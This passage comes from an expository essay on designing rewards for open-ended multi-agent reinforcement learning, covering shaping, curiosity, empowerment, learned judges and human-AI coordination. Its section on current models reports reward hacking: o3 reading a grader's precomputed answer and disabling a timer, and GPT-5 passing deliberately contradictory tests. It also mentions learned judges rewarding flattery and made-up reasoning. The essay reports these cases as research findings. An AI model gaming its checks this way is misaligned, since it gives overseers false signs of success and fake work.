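With weight w on food and 1 − w on safety, the reckless policy scores 10w, the timid one scores 10(1 − w) and the balanced one always scores 4. For any w, either the reckless or the timid policy scores at least 5, so a designer who wants some food and some safety cannot make the balanced policy the best by changing the weights.

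The designer could instead reward the smaller of the two totals, which is a single number and favours the balanced policy. But that reward depends on everything the agent has collected so far, so it is harder to learn from than a reward given at each step. Giving one goal absolute priority over another is more difficult. If a death subtracts 1,000 points and a meal adds one, then 1,001 meals outweigh a death, and a larger penalty only raises the number of meals needed.

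Vamplew and colleagues would give the agent a separate reward for each aim and let people adjust the balance between them later. This would make its choices easier to explain, and the agent could adapt quickly when priorities changed. They also consider this approach safer. The pebble collector reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

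They agree that a single number is enough for learning, imitation and some use of language. Their own proposal also creates a problem in multi-agent training, because a game in which players have several separate rewards may have no Nash equilibrium. Most importantly, someone still has to list the aims, and "behave intelligently" is no easier to write as one item on a list than as the whole reward.

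### Tasks that no reward can express

Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, not on how the agent got there. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks no such reward exists, even when the designer knows exactly what they want.

Their simplest example is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, which may be north, east, south or west. The agent's situation is just its position on the grid. Suppose it may start on any square. The reward has to make "always north" as good as any policy, so going north must be a best move on every square. The same holds for east, south and west. Every move is then a best move everywhere, so an agent that zigzags at random does as well as one that keeps going straight.

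The designer can solve this problem by including the agent's last move in the situation and rewarding the agent for repeating it. But much of what we call intelligence is a pattern over time, such as keeping a promise or not making the same mistake twice. To reward these patterns, the designer has to record the promise or the mistake, and a designer who does not know which patterns will matter cannot decide in advance what to record.

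Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm for small, fully known environments that takes a list of acceptable policies and either produces a reward that favours exactly those policies or reports that none exists. This is of limited help for general intelligence, because the designer must already have the list. They proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The designer therefore has to know which environment the agent will be in, and in an open-ended process the environments keep changing.

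Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles over histories. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice, plus a fifth about time. A reward r and a discount γ then exist such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

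Here t·h is a history that begins with step t and continues with h, and u measures how good a history is. The value of the whole history is the reward for the first step plus the discounted value of the rest. If the preferences break any of the five axioms, no such reward exists.

The first axiom, completeness, is hard to satisfy for "intelligence". It requires judging, for every pair of histories, that one is better or that they are equally good. Suppose one simulated society develops mathematics and another develops diplomacy. Someone who thinks that neither is more intelligent, and that they are not equal either, has preferences that no reward can represent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that using a reward excludes goals with incomparable values, usually without anyone noticing. This may be less a problem with rewards than with our idea of intelligence,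 which is not precise enough to rank everything an agent might do.

### Rare rewards and how to add hints

Even when a reward is correct, an agent can't learn from it without sometimes earning it. An agent that moves at random, for example, will rarely score a goal, so it learns little from a reward for scoring. This problem is called sparse reward. An agent that must make 20 right choices in a row, with four options each time, will succeed by chance about once in a trillion attempts.

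Reward shaping means adding smaller rewards along the way to a goal, but the agent may collect these rewards and ignore the goal. Klassen (2016) illustrates this in lecture slides with a bicycle that must pass through four positions in a row to reach a goal worth 100 points. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move between positions, so going straight to the goal earns 97. To help, the designer adds 3 points for every move forward. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, which it can do forever.

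Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form a bonus must take to avoid this. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising it is. For a move from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount the agent applies to each further step into the future. The agent gains when it moves somewhere more promising and pays the gain back if it returns. In Klassen's example there is no discount, so γ is 1. The four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9:

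| | No bonus | 3 for each move forward | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| To the goal after 50 trips forward and back | −3 | 156 | 6 |

The potential-based bonus adds 9 to the total for any route from the first position to the goal, because the potentials of the positions in between cancel out. It therefore cannot change which route is best. Ng and colleagues proved that this holds in general, and that any other kind of bonus leads the agent to worse behaviour in at least some environments.

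In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. This is specification gaming, in which an agent earns the reward as written in a way its designer did not intend. In a teaching example from Brown University (2024) with the same flaw, a robot footballer rewarded for touching the ball may get more reward from doing that than from scoring.

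The ideal potential for shaping is the value of each situation under the best possible play. For a bicycle, the distance to the goal gives a reasonable estimate of that value. For a society, the designer would need to know how close each state of affairs is to producing general intelligence. The designer must also still specify the goal, because a potential can only speed up learning towards it.

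Engineers often do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that may change the best policy. A recent compromise is to keep the bonus small. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which trains AI agents to search for information, scores each answer from 0 to 1 and adds up to 0.25 for useful progress. A perfect answer always scores higher than a worthless one, and the agent can still learn from differences in progress when all its answers get the same score. But a worse answer can outscore a better one. For example, an answer worth 0.4 with full progress gets 0.65, more than an answer worth 0.6 with none.

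### Shaping with several agents

The guarantee partly holds when several agents learn together. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved that if each player receives its own potential-based bonus, the game keeps the same Nash equilibria, whether it is zero-sum or mixed-motive. They also showed that other bonuses can change the equilibria.

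However, a mixed-motive game may have many equilibria, and the theorem does not determine which one the agents will reach. Suppose two hunters each get 4 if they hunt a stag together and 3 if they each catch a hare, while anyone who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Hunting stags together and hunting hares are both equilibria. A hint that makes hares look promising does not change this, but it may lead the learners to settle for hares. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) warns that a fixed potential may steer agents to a less desirable equilibrium, and *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that performance can go up or down. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, so this is a problem mainly for the societies Sutskever had in mind.

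Researchers are now trying to automate the hints. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes potentials based on visual input. *ARMS* (2026) constructs shaped rewards for games where success is rare. It includes a proof that, in deterministic games, replacing a reward with any other that ranks all courses of play in the same order preserves the equilibria. This allows much more freedom than adding potentials, but it requires a correct ranking, which an open-ended world lacks.

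### Hand-made rewards in Dota 2, evolved ones in Capture the Flag

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the Dota 2 world champions, needed a lot of guidance during self-play, even though the game has a clear winner. In an earlier test with its one-against-one bot, OpenAI rewarded only winning and losing. The bot reached the level of a good semi-professional, but it learned about ten times more slowly and did not become as strong as the best version.

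For the five-player game, people who knew Dota wrote a long list of rewards. As Berner, Brockman and colleagues describe in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a win was worth 5 and a death −1, with smaller amounts for gold, experience and health. Killing an enemy hero had a reward of −0.6, because a kill also brings so much gold and experience that the agents would otherwise have valued it too highly. You have to know the game well to get such a detail right, and nobody has that kind of knowledge of a society that does not exist yet.

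The designers also had to decide how selfish each of the five heroes should be. They used a setting called team spirit, τ:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero i earned by its own actions, ρ̄ is the team's average and rᵢ is the reward the hero was trained on. Suppose one hero earns 2 and the other four earn nothing. At τ = 0 the first hero keeps the full 2, and at τ = 1 each of the five gets 0.4. A low τ makes it easier to learn, early in training, which of a hero's actions led to reward, while a high τ favours what is good for the team, so OpenAI raised τ during training. The heroes' cooperation therefore came partly from the reward, not only from competition.

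DeepMind used an evolutionary process to help set the rewards for agents playing a version of Capture the Flag based on the video game Quake III Arena. In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained a population of 30 agents in teams. Each agent learned by trying to maximise its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. From time to time, a copy of a stronger agent replaced a weak one, and the copy's internal rewards were changed slightly at random. Rewards that led to wins spread through the population. The trained agents won more often than strong human players.

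This is an attractive answer to the shaping problem, because nobody had to decide how much picking up a flag was worth. But people still chose which events could be rewarded, and evolution could compare the agents only because each match had a winner. The method finds good intermediate rewards for a known goal, so it would have no basis for selecting agents in a simulated village where nobody wins.

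### Current models still game their rewards

Evidence from 2025 suggests that more capable systems still exploit rewards in ways their designers did not intend. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, including all 21 attempts at one task. When asked to make a program faster, o3 searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already computed, returned it, and disabled the part of the timer that would have measured its speed properly. On a broader set of software tasks, the rate was only 0.7%. METR suspected that the rates differed because the model could see how the research tasks would be scored.

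Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this behaviour. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini found something similar in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), where they altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could pass only by breaking the instructions, and GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of tasks.

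These models learned from a vast amount of human text as well as from rewards, so they differ greatly from agents that develop in a simulation. But they had clear instructions, and the researchers could recognise cheating because they knew what an honest solution looked like. An open-ended world has no such solution to compare against. OpenAI's researchers had never said whether agents were allowed to ride on boxes, so box surfing could be called either a cheat or an invention. The same would be true of most of what a simulated society came up with.

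## Substitutes for a written reward: curiosity, fitness and learned judges

Nobody can write a reward for intelligent behaviour, so researchers have looked for substitute signals. An agent might earn reward for learning something, gaining control over its surroundings, surviving and having offspring, or pleasing a judge. Each signal has produced useful behaviour that no designer specified, but each also lets agents earn reward without becoming more capable.

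### Surprise as a reward

Curiosity is the best-known intrinsic reward. In its simplest form, it is the error of a prediction:

r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

xₜ is what the agent observes at step t, aₜ is its action, and φ turns an observation into a short list of numbers. The network f predicts that list for the next observation. Because f keeps training on what the agent sees, familiar places stop being surprising and the agent has to go elsewhere for reward.

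Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments. The agents received neither the score nor a signal that a game had ended, yet they outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the choice of φ. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out bricks. The agent learned to keep the ball in play because each missing brick made the pattern less familiar, while losing brought back the original wall.

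Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents do well in games partly because designers draw players onward by putting new things where progress takes them, so seeking novelty and playing well often coincide. In games where they did not coincide, a curious agent could do worse than one acting at random.

The researchers also put curiosity-driven players on both sides of Pong. The rallies grew longer until they exceeded what the game's software could handle. Pong is zero-sum when players are rewarded for points, but two players rewarded for seeing something new both benefit from keeping the ball moving. Replacing the score with curiosity can therefore remove the competition that makes self-play work.

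Rewarding prediction error has a well-known flaw, the "noisy TV" problem. Static on a television is impossible to predict, so an agent that seeks surprise can watch it for ever. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, whereas agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

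An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching a television that shows random noise. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats this as reward hacking. It applies Ng, Harada and Russell's potential-based shaping, with the prediction error as the potential, so that the agent gains no net reward from a period of watching.

### Random network distillation

Another remedy is to choose a prediction problem with no randomness in it. In random network distillation, a "target" network g starts with random weights that never change, and a second network ĝ learns to copy its output. The bonus for an observation x is

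i = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The copy predicts the target's output accurately for familiar kinds of observation and poorly for new ones, so its error measures novelty. The target always gives the same output for the same image, so the agent gets almost no reward for watching a coin toss between two familiar outcomes.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. These were the average scores:

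| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Game score plus random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Game score only | 2,497 |
| Game score plus prediction-error curiosity | 400 |

The last agent had found a noisy TV, a source of unpredictable outcomes, in the game itself. The test randomly repeated some actions to stop agents memorising a fixed sequence of moves. An agent at the boundary between two rooms therefore could not predict which one it would be in next, so it went back and forth between them.

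*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) later compared several bonuses using the same underlying learning algorithm. An older bonus based on counting visits matched the newer ones on Montezuma's Revenge. But the paper tested the distillation bonus without some of the techniques used with it in the original work.

The method also did not lead to long-term planning. To finish the first level, a player has to leave easier doors shut and save two keys for the last two doors. The agent rarely did this, because opening a door earned an immediate reward. Once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often did dangerous things repeatedly, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Such moments are hard to reach and so were rare in its experience, which may have kept the bonus high. The agent scored −3 in Pitfall!, where people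 average 6,464 points.

Novelty can also be endless and worthless. *BAMDP Shaping* describes a television that shows an infinite series of new images, which could hold an agent's attention forever even if the agent lost interest in repeated images.

### Learning progress

An agent could instead earn reward for improving its predictions. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes it as the first solution to the noisy-TV problem. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use the reward

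r = E[log e_old] − log e_new

where e_new is the error of the current prediction model and e_old is the error of the model before its last update. A second network estimates the old model's expected error, so there is no need to store the old model. With made-up errors, the two kinds of curiosity compare like this:

| What the agent watches | Old error | New error | Reward for surprise | Reward for progress |
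|---|---|---|---|---|
| A room it knows well | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A lever that opens a door | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Static on a television | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Hou and colleagues tested their method, which rewards learning progress, on a simple task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Without noise, it explored 76.5% of the possible states, and the best rival explored 91%. They then added an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's view with random numbers. Their method still explored 67% of the states and that rival 61%, while an older curiosity method fell from 91% to 13%. Rewarding learning progress therefore protects an agent from noise, but reduces how much it explores where there is none.

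The choice of formula also made a large difference in a simpler test. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid in which half of the squares show random patterns and half can be learned, and tests two curiosity rewards that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. After 35,000 steps, the average error on the learnable squares was 7.1 with one reward and 2.9 with the other. The higher figure is about as large as the unavoidable error on the random squares.

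Like self-play and PAIRED's regret, learning progress favours problems at the edge of the agent's ability. However, an agent on a large beach could make steady progress by memorising the position of every pebble, a weakness that *OMNI* was designed to address.

Other agents keep learning, so a model of their behaviour keeps going out of date, and a curious agent may become absorbed in watching them. This could help it understand them or distract it from everything else. There is little direct evidence. In a master's thesis, *Novelty-promoting behaviour in agents*, Sharma (2025) added a prediction-error bonus to two team tasks. The bonus lowered the reward when agents had to balance a ball on a platform together, and raised it when each had to find its own way to a target.

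### Empowerment

An agent can also earn reward for having influence over what happens next. *Empowerment* (2013) defines this as the capacity of the channel between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register. In a situation s, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

A is the agent's action, S′ is the situation that follows, and H is uncertainty measured in bits. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. The formula's value is largest when the agent can bring about many different outcomes and each action has a predictable result.

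Suppose a room has four doors that lead to four different places. If the agent picks a door at random, an onlooker has 2 bits of uncertainty about where it will end up, and none after learning which door it picked, so the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. In a second room, all four doors are locked, so every action leaves the agent where it is and its empowerment is 0. An agent rewarded for empowerment would stay out of the second room or learn to carry a key.

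Static does not attract this agent, because its actions don't change the pattern, but a television with a working remote control does. A choice of 64 channels offers 6 bits, three times as much as the four doors. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that the agent may stay in a small area where it can switch between many states.

Empowerment is also hard to compute, because the agent needs the best mix of actions for every situation it might enter. The largest demonstration so far, *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), avoids an exact calculation by learning skills. In this kind of training, the agent receives a label and earns reward if the label can be worked out from its behaviour, so different labels come to stand for different skills (*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The paper estimates a situation's empowerment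 from the number of distinguishable skills available there, then trains a second policy to seek situations where the estimate is high.

They tried this in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. The agents learned to gather resources, make and use tools, and build houses at night, when enemies appear. This is impressive because the reward specified none of these behaviors. But the researchers still had to decide what was worth controlling, and they restricted empowerment to the contents of the agent's inventory. Without a restriction, an agent can gain empowerment by controlling something meaningless, and control over its own health would include the ability to make itself ill. In other tests, they restricted empowerment to the position of a ball or of some cubes.

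*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) models each agent as treating the others' actions as noise that interferes with its own control. When a tendon joined two agents of unequal strength, one came to dominate the other, while agents of similar strength cooperated. In a simulated flock of 125, selfish empowerment split the group into two bands heading in opposite directions. Earlier researchers' flock stayed together under a closely related reward for keeping many possible futures open, so small changes in an intrinsic reward can evidently produce very different group behavior.

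### Population growth as a source of pressure

Natural selection never had a designer who defined good behaviour, which makes fitness an appealing substitute. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, named their method after Thomas Malthus, who argued that rising incomes led to rising populations. They spread several "species" over a set of islands. All the members of a species share one neural network, and each island runs its own copy of a game. After each round, the share μ(i) of a species that lives on island i shifts in the direction that increases

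Σᵢ μ(i) [φᵢ − η log μ(i)]

where φᵢ is the average reward its members earned on island i. The second part of the formula, with strength η, keeps some members on the poorer islands. Success on an island therefore makes it more crowded, and a strategy that worked well with few neighbours may stop working.

The game Clamity shows how crowding can lead agents to explore. Each agent starts as a clam larva in the middle of a map and can settle at any time. Once settled, it stays there and collects food until the game ends after 250 steps. The richest sites are more than ten steps away. A lone agent never discovers them because it learns to settle immediately, since every step of delay reduces the food it collects. On a crowded island, clams whose shells touch get no food, so agents learn to spread out and eventually reach the rich sites.

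Agents trained on crowded islands went straight to these sites even when the researchers tested them alone. Agents trained alone never learned to do this, and those with a curiosity bonus only occasionally came across the sites. A fixed population of 32 also found them, but less consistently, and later went back to settling immediately.

In another game, agents earned more by eating only one kind of shrub, and each kind grew better when other agents ate its competitors. Four species, each with its own network, earned more than a single species did, both in total and per agent. Each of the four networks could specialise in one diet, whereas a single network had to learn both diets and when to use each.

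These are good results for population pressure, but the fitness in the formula was the reward from the game, and Leibo and colleagues had still set that reward by deciding how much food a clam should get.

### Rewards for kin and survival

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each agent a string of artificial genes and a share in the success of its relatives:

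r*ᵢ = Σⱼ h(gᵢ, gⱼ) rⱼ

Here rⱼ is agent j's own reward, and h is the fraction of genes that i and j share. Suppose that an agent lowers its own reward by c when it cooperates and raises the other agent's by b. Cooperating is worthwhile under this reward if hb is greater than c, which biologists call Hamilton's rule. If b is 2 and c is 1, an agent gains by helping a relative that shares four of its six genes, but not one that shares only two.

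The researchers created 64 agents, one for each combination of six genes with two variants each, and had them play this game with one another. The agents learned to cooperate with close relatives and defect against distant ones, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the shared reward, they all defected. This confirms that the learning method works, but the rule follows directly from the reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether kinship would lead to more intelligent behaviour.

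The more ambitious idea is to reward survival. Rosseau and colleagues propose three versions: a point at each step for every distinct set of genes still alive, a point for every birth minus one for every death, or a point at each step for every living agent. All three give more weight to closer relatives. They plan to test all three in Neural MMO, a game world where agents gather food and fight. *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula*, the 2022 version of the work, also left the open-ended world to future work.

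Some evidence supports the last version. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) designed a reward for worlds where agents compete for limited resources to survive and replicate. According to Rosseau and colleagues, the agents learned to survive and reproduce in a world with teams and a changing population, but this was not clear proof that new kinds of social behaviour would emerge.

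A survival reward is easy to write, but it moves the design work into the rules of the world. In the planned version of Neural MMO, an agent loses one health point per step, finds food in forests and gives a quarter of its health and resources to each child. Changing these numbers changes which way of life is best. If a safe corner has plenty of food, the best policy may be to stay there and have children. Burda and colleagues noticed the same dependence in Breakout, where rewarding an agent with a point for every step it stays alive is enough to produce a high score, because the game's designers made it impossible to stay alive without hitting the ball.

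This is still some progress, because people know how to make food scarce but not how to score intelligence. But none of these experiments has come close to solving the problem raised by the pebble collector, which is how to build a world that requires general intelligence.

### Learning a reward from judges

People often recognise good behaviour that they could not define. Christiano, Leike and colleagues turned this into a practical method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of an agent and chose the better one, and a network learned a reward R that would explain their choices:

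P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If clip A's reward is 1 point higher than clip B's, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The agent then trains on the learned reward, R, so a few hundred human judgements can guide millions of training steps. A simulated leg learned to do a backflip this way, and the same approach later became a standard way to train chatbots.

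A language model can take over the judging, as Gemini did for SIMA 2, or write the reward as code. People then don't have to watch every clip, and a model can assess behaviour that no simple formula covers, such as whether a villager kept a promise. But the agent still trains against an imperfect copy of human judgement.

Optimising hard against such a copy eventually makes behaviour worse. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2023 by letting one fixed reward model play the part of the human judge and training other models to imitate it. They tracked how far training had moved a policy π from its starting point π₀, using

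K = E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

where y is an output and the average is over outputs from π. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, true reward at first rises roughly as √K, so moving four times as far doubles the gain. Then it peaks and falls. Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model.

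*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a learned judge's score keeps rising after real quality has stalled and begun to fall, so the score does not show when quality has peaked. In language models, the extra points come from longer answers, agreeing with the user and made-up reasoning. There is also no general way yet to predict how far a policy can safely move for a given number of human comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that earlier work often took the judge as given and did not address this question, and its own theory is a step towards an answer.

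A company training a chatbot can check the results with people and stop training near the point where quality peaks. An open-ended process is supposed to keep going, which takes agents further and further from the examples the judge was trained on. People could supply new comparisons, but only while they understood what the agents were doing.

### Rewards from measured consequences

Human judgement may also hold agents back. David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that an agent cannot discover a better strategy if its judges fail to see that it is better. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. An expert who reads a cake recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports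 that it tastes good is supplying a grounded reward.

Many measurable signals could serve as rewards, including exam results, energy use, profit and carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton accept that maximising any one of them would not give people a general-purpose assistant they could steer. They therefore suggest a second neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjust the combination according to the user's satisfaction. The agent optimises measured signals within a system that optimises the user's feedback on the results.

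Silver and Sutton's best evidence for learning from consequences is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the checker had a fixed definition of success. Silver and Sutton outline the steerable reward but don't report an experiment testing it.

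The sketch could fail at both levels. A language tutor rewarded for exam results might drill its student in exam technique, and a system that adjusts the reward to satisfy the user might learn to flatter them. Silver and Sutton reply that people can correct a bad reward gradually, as they do when they see others gaming a target, but concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. Critics have also objected to the plan on safety grounds. The proposal's new contribution to general intelligence is that many users with many goals would supply a far wider range of tasks than any one designer could. It is less useful in a simulated village, which has no outside users and only the measurements that its programmers put in.

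### The missing signal

Training general intelligence directly would require a signal that keeps rising as an agent becomes more generally able, and that the agent cannot raise more easily in some other way. Winning at Go against an equal opponent comes fairly close to meeting the second requirement, but it measures ability at only one game. Learning progress can serve as a reward in any world, but an agent can earn it more easily by memorising the details of pebbles than by understanding tides.

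Researchers could reward an agent for performing well on a broad set of unfamiliar tasks, which is how they already test for general ability. Because tasks stop being unfamiliar once an agent trains on them, this would require an endless supply of new ones, each with a reliable way to check success. Mathematics comes closest to this, because a proof checker can grade any number of new problems, but nobody has an equivalent for judging whether two simulated villagers have negotiated well.

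## Cooperation and learning with people

The society that Sutskever described would depend on trade, negotiation and agreements, and its members would eventually have to work with people. The case for self-play is much weaker here than in Go, where the minimax theorem guarantees that a safe strategy exists. When agents' interests overlap, how well a strategy works depends on the partner, and self-play prepares an agent for a partner just like itself.

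### Why the guarantee disappears

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games between an AI and a person to show how an AI that assumes perfect play can benefit from an opponent's mistakes but be hurt by a partner's. In the zero-sum game, the AI picks the option that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person blunders. In the other game, both players receive the same reward, so the AI picks the option that gives each player 8 points if the person plays perfectly. The person blunders, and both get 1, the worst result available.

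Two perfectly competent partners can also fail together. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. Each driver gets +1 if both keep left or both keep right, and −1 if they choose differently and crash. An agent trains against a copy of itself that drives on the left with probability p. Its average reward is

2p − 1 for driving on the left, and 1 − 2p for driving on the right

If p is above one half, left pays better and training pushes p up to 1. If p is below one half, training pushes it down to 0. The random starting weights therefore settle the matter. Say one run starts at p = 0.52 and another at p = 0.48:

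| Pairing after training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| First agent with its copy (both drive on the left) | +1 |
| Second agent with its copy (both drive on the right) | +1 |
| First agent with second agent | −1 |

More training would not help, because each agent already gets the maximum reward and would get less by trying the other side. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because if two separate runs each reach an equilibrium, player 1 from one run and player 2 from the other also form an equilibrium with the same value.

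In the driving game, choosing a side by tossing a coin guarantees an average payoff of exactly 0 whatever the other driver does, but it leads to a crash half the time.

### Noam Brown's argument

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built superhuman poker programs, thinks many people expect too much of self-play for this reason. In an interview for Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), he described the analogy they draw. AlphaGo first learned from human games, then gained from searching ahead, and its successors became far stronger than any human through self-play. Language models have learned from human text and gained from long reasoning, so self-play looks to them like the last step to superintelligence.

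Brown objects that Go is a two-player zero-sum game. In such games, self-play converges on a strategy that cannot lose on average, which is what a Go player wants. Outside them, the same strategy may be useless, and someone has to choose another objective for the agents. A model rewarded for setting mathematics problems that another model cannot solve can simply set 30-digit multiplications. *Lecture 06* (2025), a listener's notes on Brown's October 2025 lecture at Berkeley, records him as saying that people's intuition about self-play is "basically overfit" to games like Go and chess.

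Poker already shows part of the problem. An unbeatable poker program wins money from weak players, but less than a human expert who notices that one of them folds too easily. The lecture notes suggest that what we really want may be the best response to a population:

maximise E[u(π, q)], with the partner q drawn from a population P

Here u(π, q) is the reward that policy π earns with partner q. In ordinary self-play, the only partner is π itself. For an agent that will work with people, P should contain people, but training with them is slow and expensive. Most research on cooperation since 2019 has looked for a cheaper substitute.

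### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup, and serve it for a joint reward of 20. Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. Another trained with a network that had learned to imitate people from only about eight recorded games per kitchen.

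The agents trained with other agents did very well with their usual partners, but with a stand-in for a human player they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, assigned each to one type of agent, and had them play in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation network scored best in three kitchens and about as well as the best rival in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant.

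The failures were much like the driving example. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, an agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while its human partner filled the bottom one.

The gap was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people worked out the agents' habits and planned around them. A pair can therefore get a respectable joint score even when the human does all the adapting.

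### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They have a limited number of hints to help each other play the cards in order, for up to 25 points. Self-play agents develop private codes for these hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play, which no person would guess.

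Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to prevent such codes by using a game's symmetries. Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, so during training their method randomly relabels the colours for one of the partners. A code that depends on "red" then stops working, and the agent has to find a way of playing that works however the colours are labelled.

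Suppose two strangers must pull the same lever out of ten without talking. Nine identical levers pay 1 point each, and one odd lever pays 0.9. An agent trained by ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, and a stranger trained the same way would match it one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. If training randomly relabels the identical levers for each agent, the odd lever is the only one the partners can reliably agree on, so they learn to pull it and get 0.9.

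*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) measured how far this goes in three-player Hanabi, and introduced a method whose basic version uses no conventions at all. The agents played with their own copies, with agents from other training runs of the same method, and with Clone Bot, which imitates human players:

| Method | With its own copies | With agents from other runs | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
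| Off-Belief Learning, basic version | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

The newer method loses about three and a half points when playing with its own copies, but in return it plays almost as well with unfamiliar agents trained the same way. With the human imitator, it scores less than one point higher than Other-Play. An agent can evidently stop inventing private conventions without learning the ones people use. Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which a designer can write for coloured cards but probably not for a simulated society.

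### Varied partners and varied kitchens

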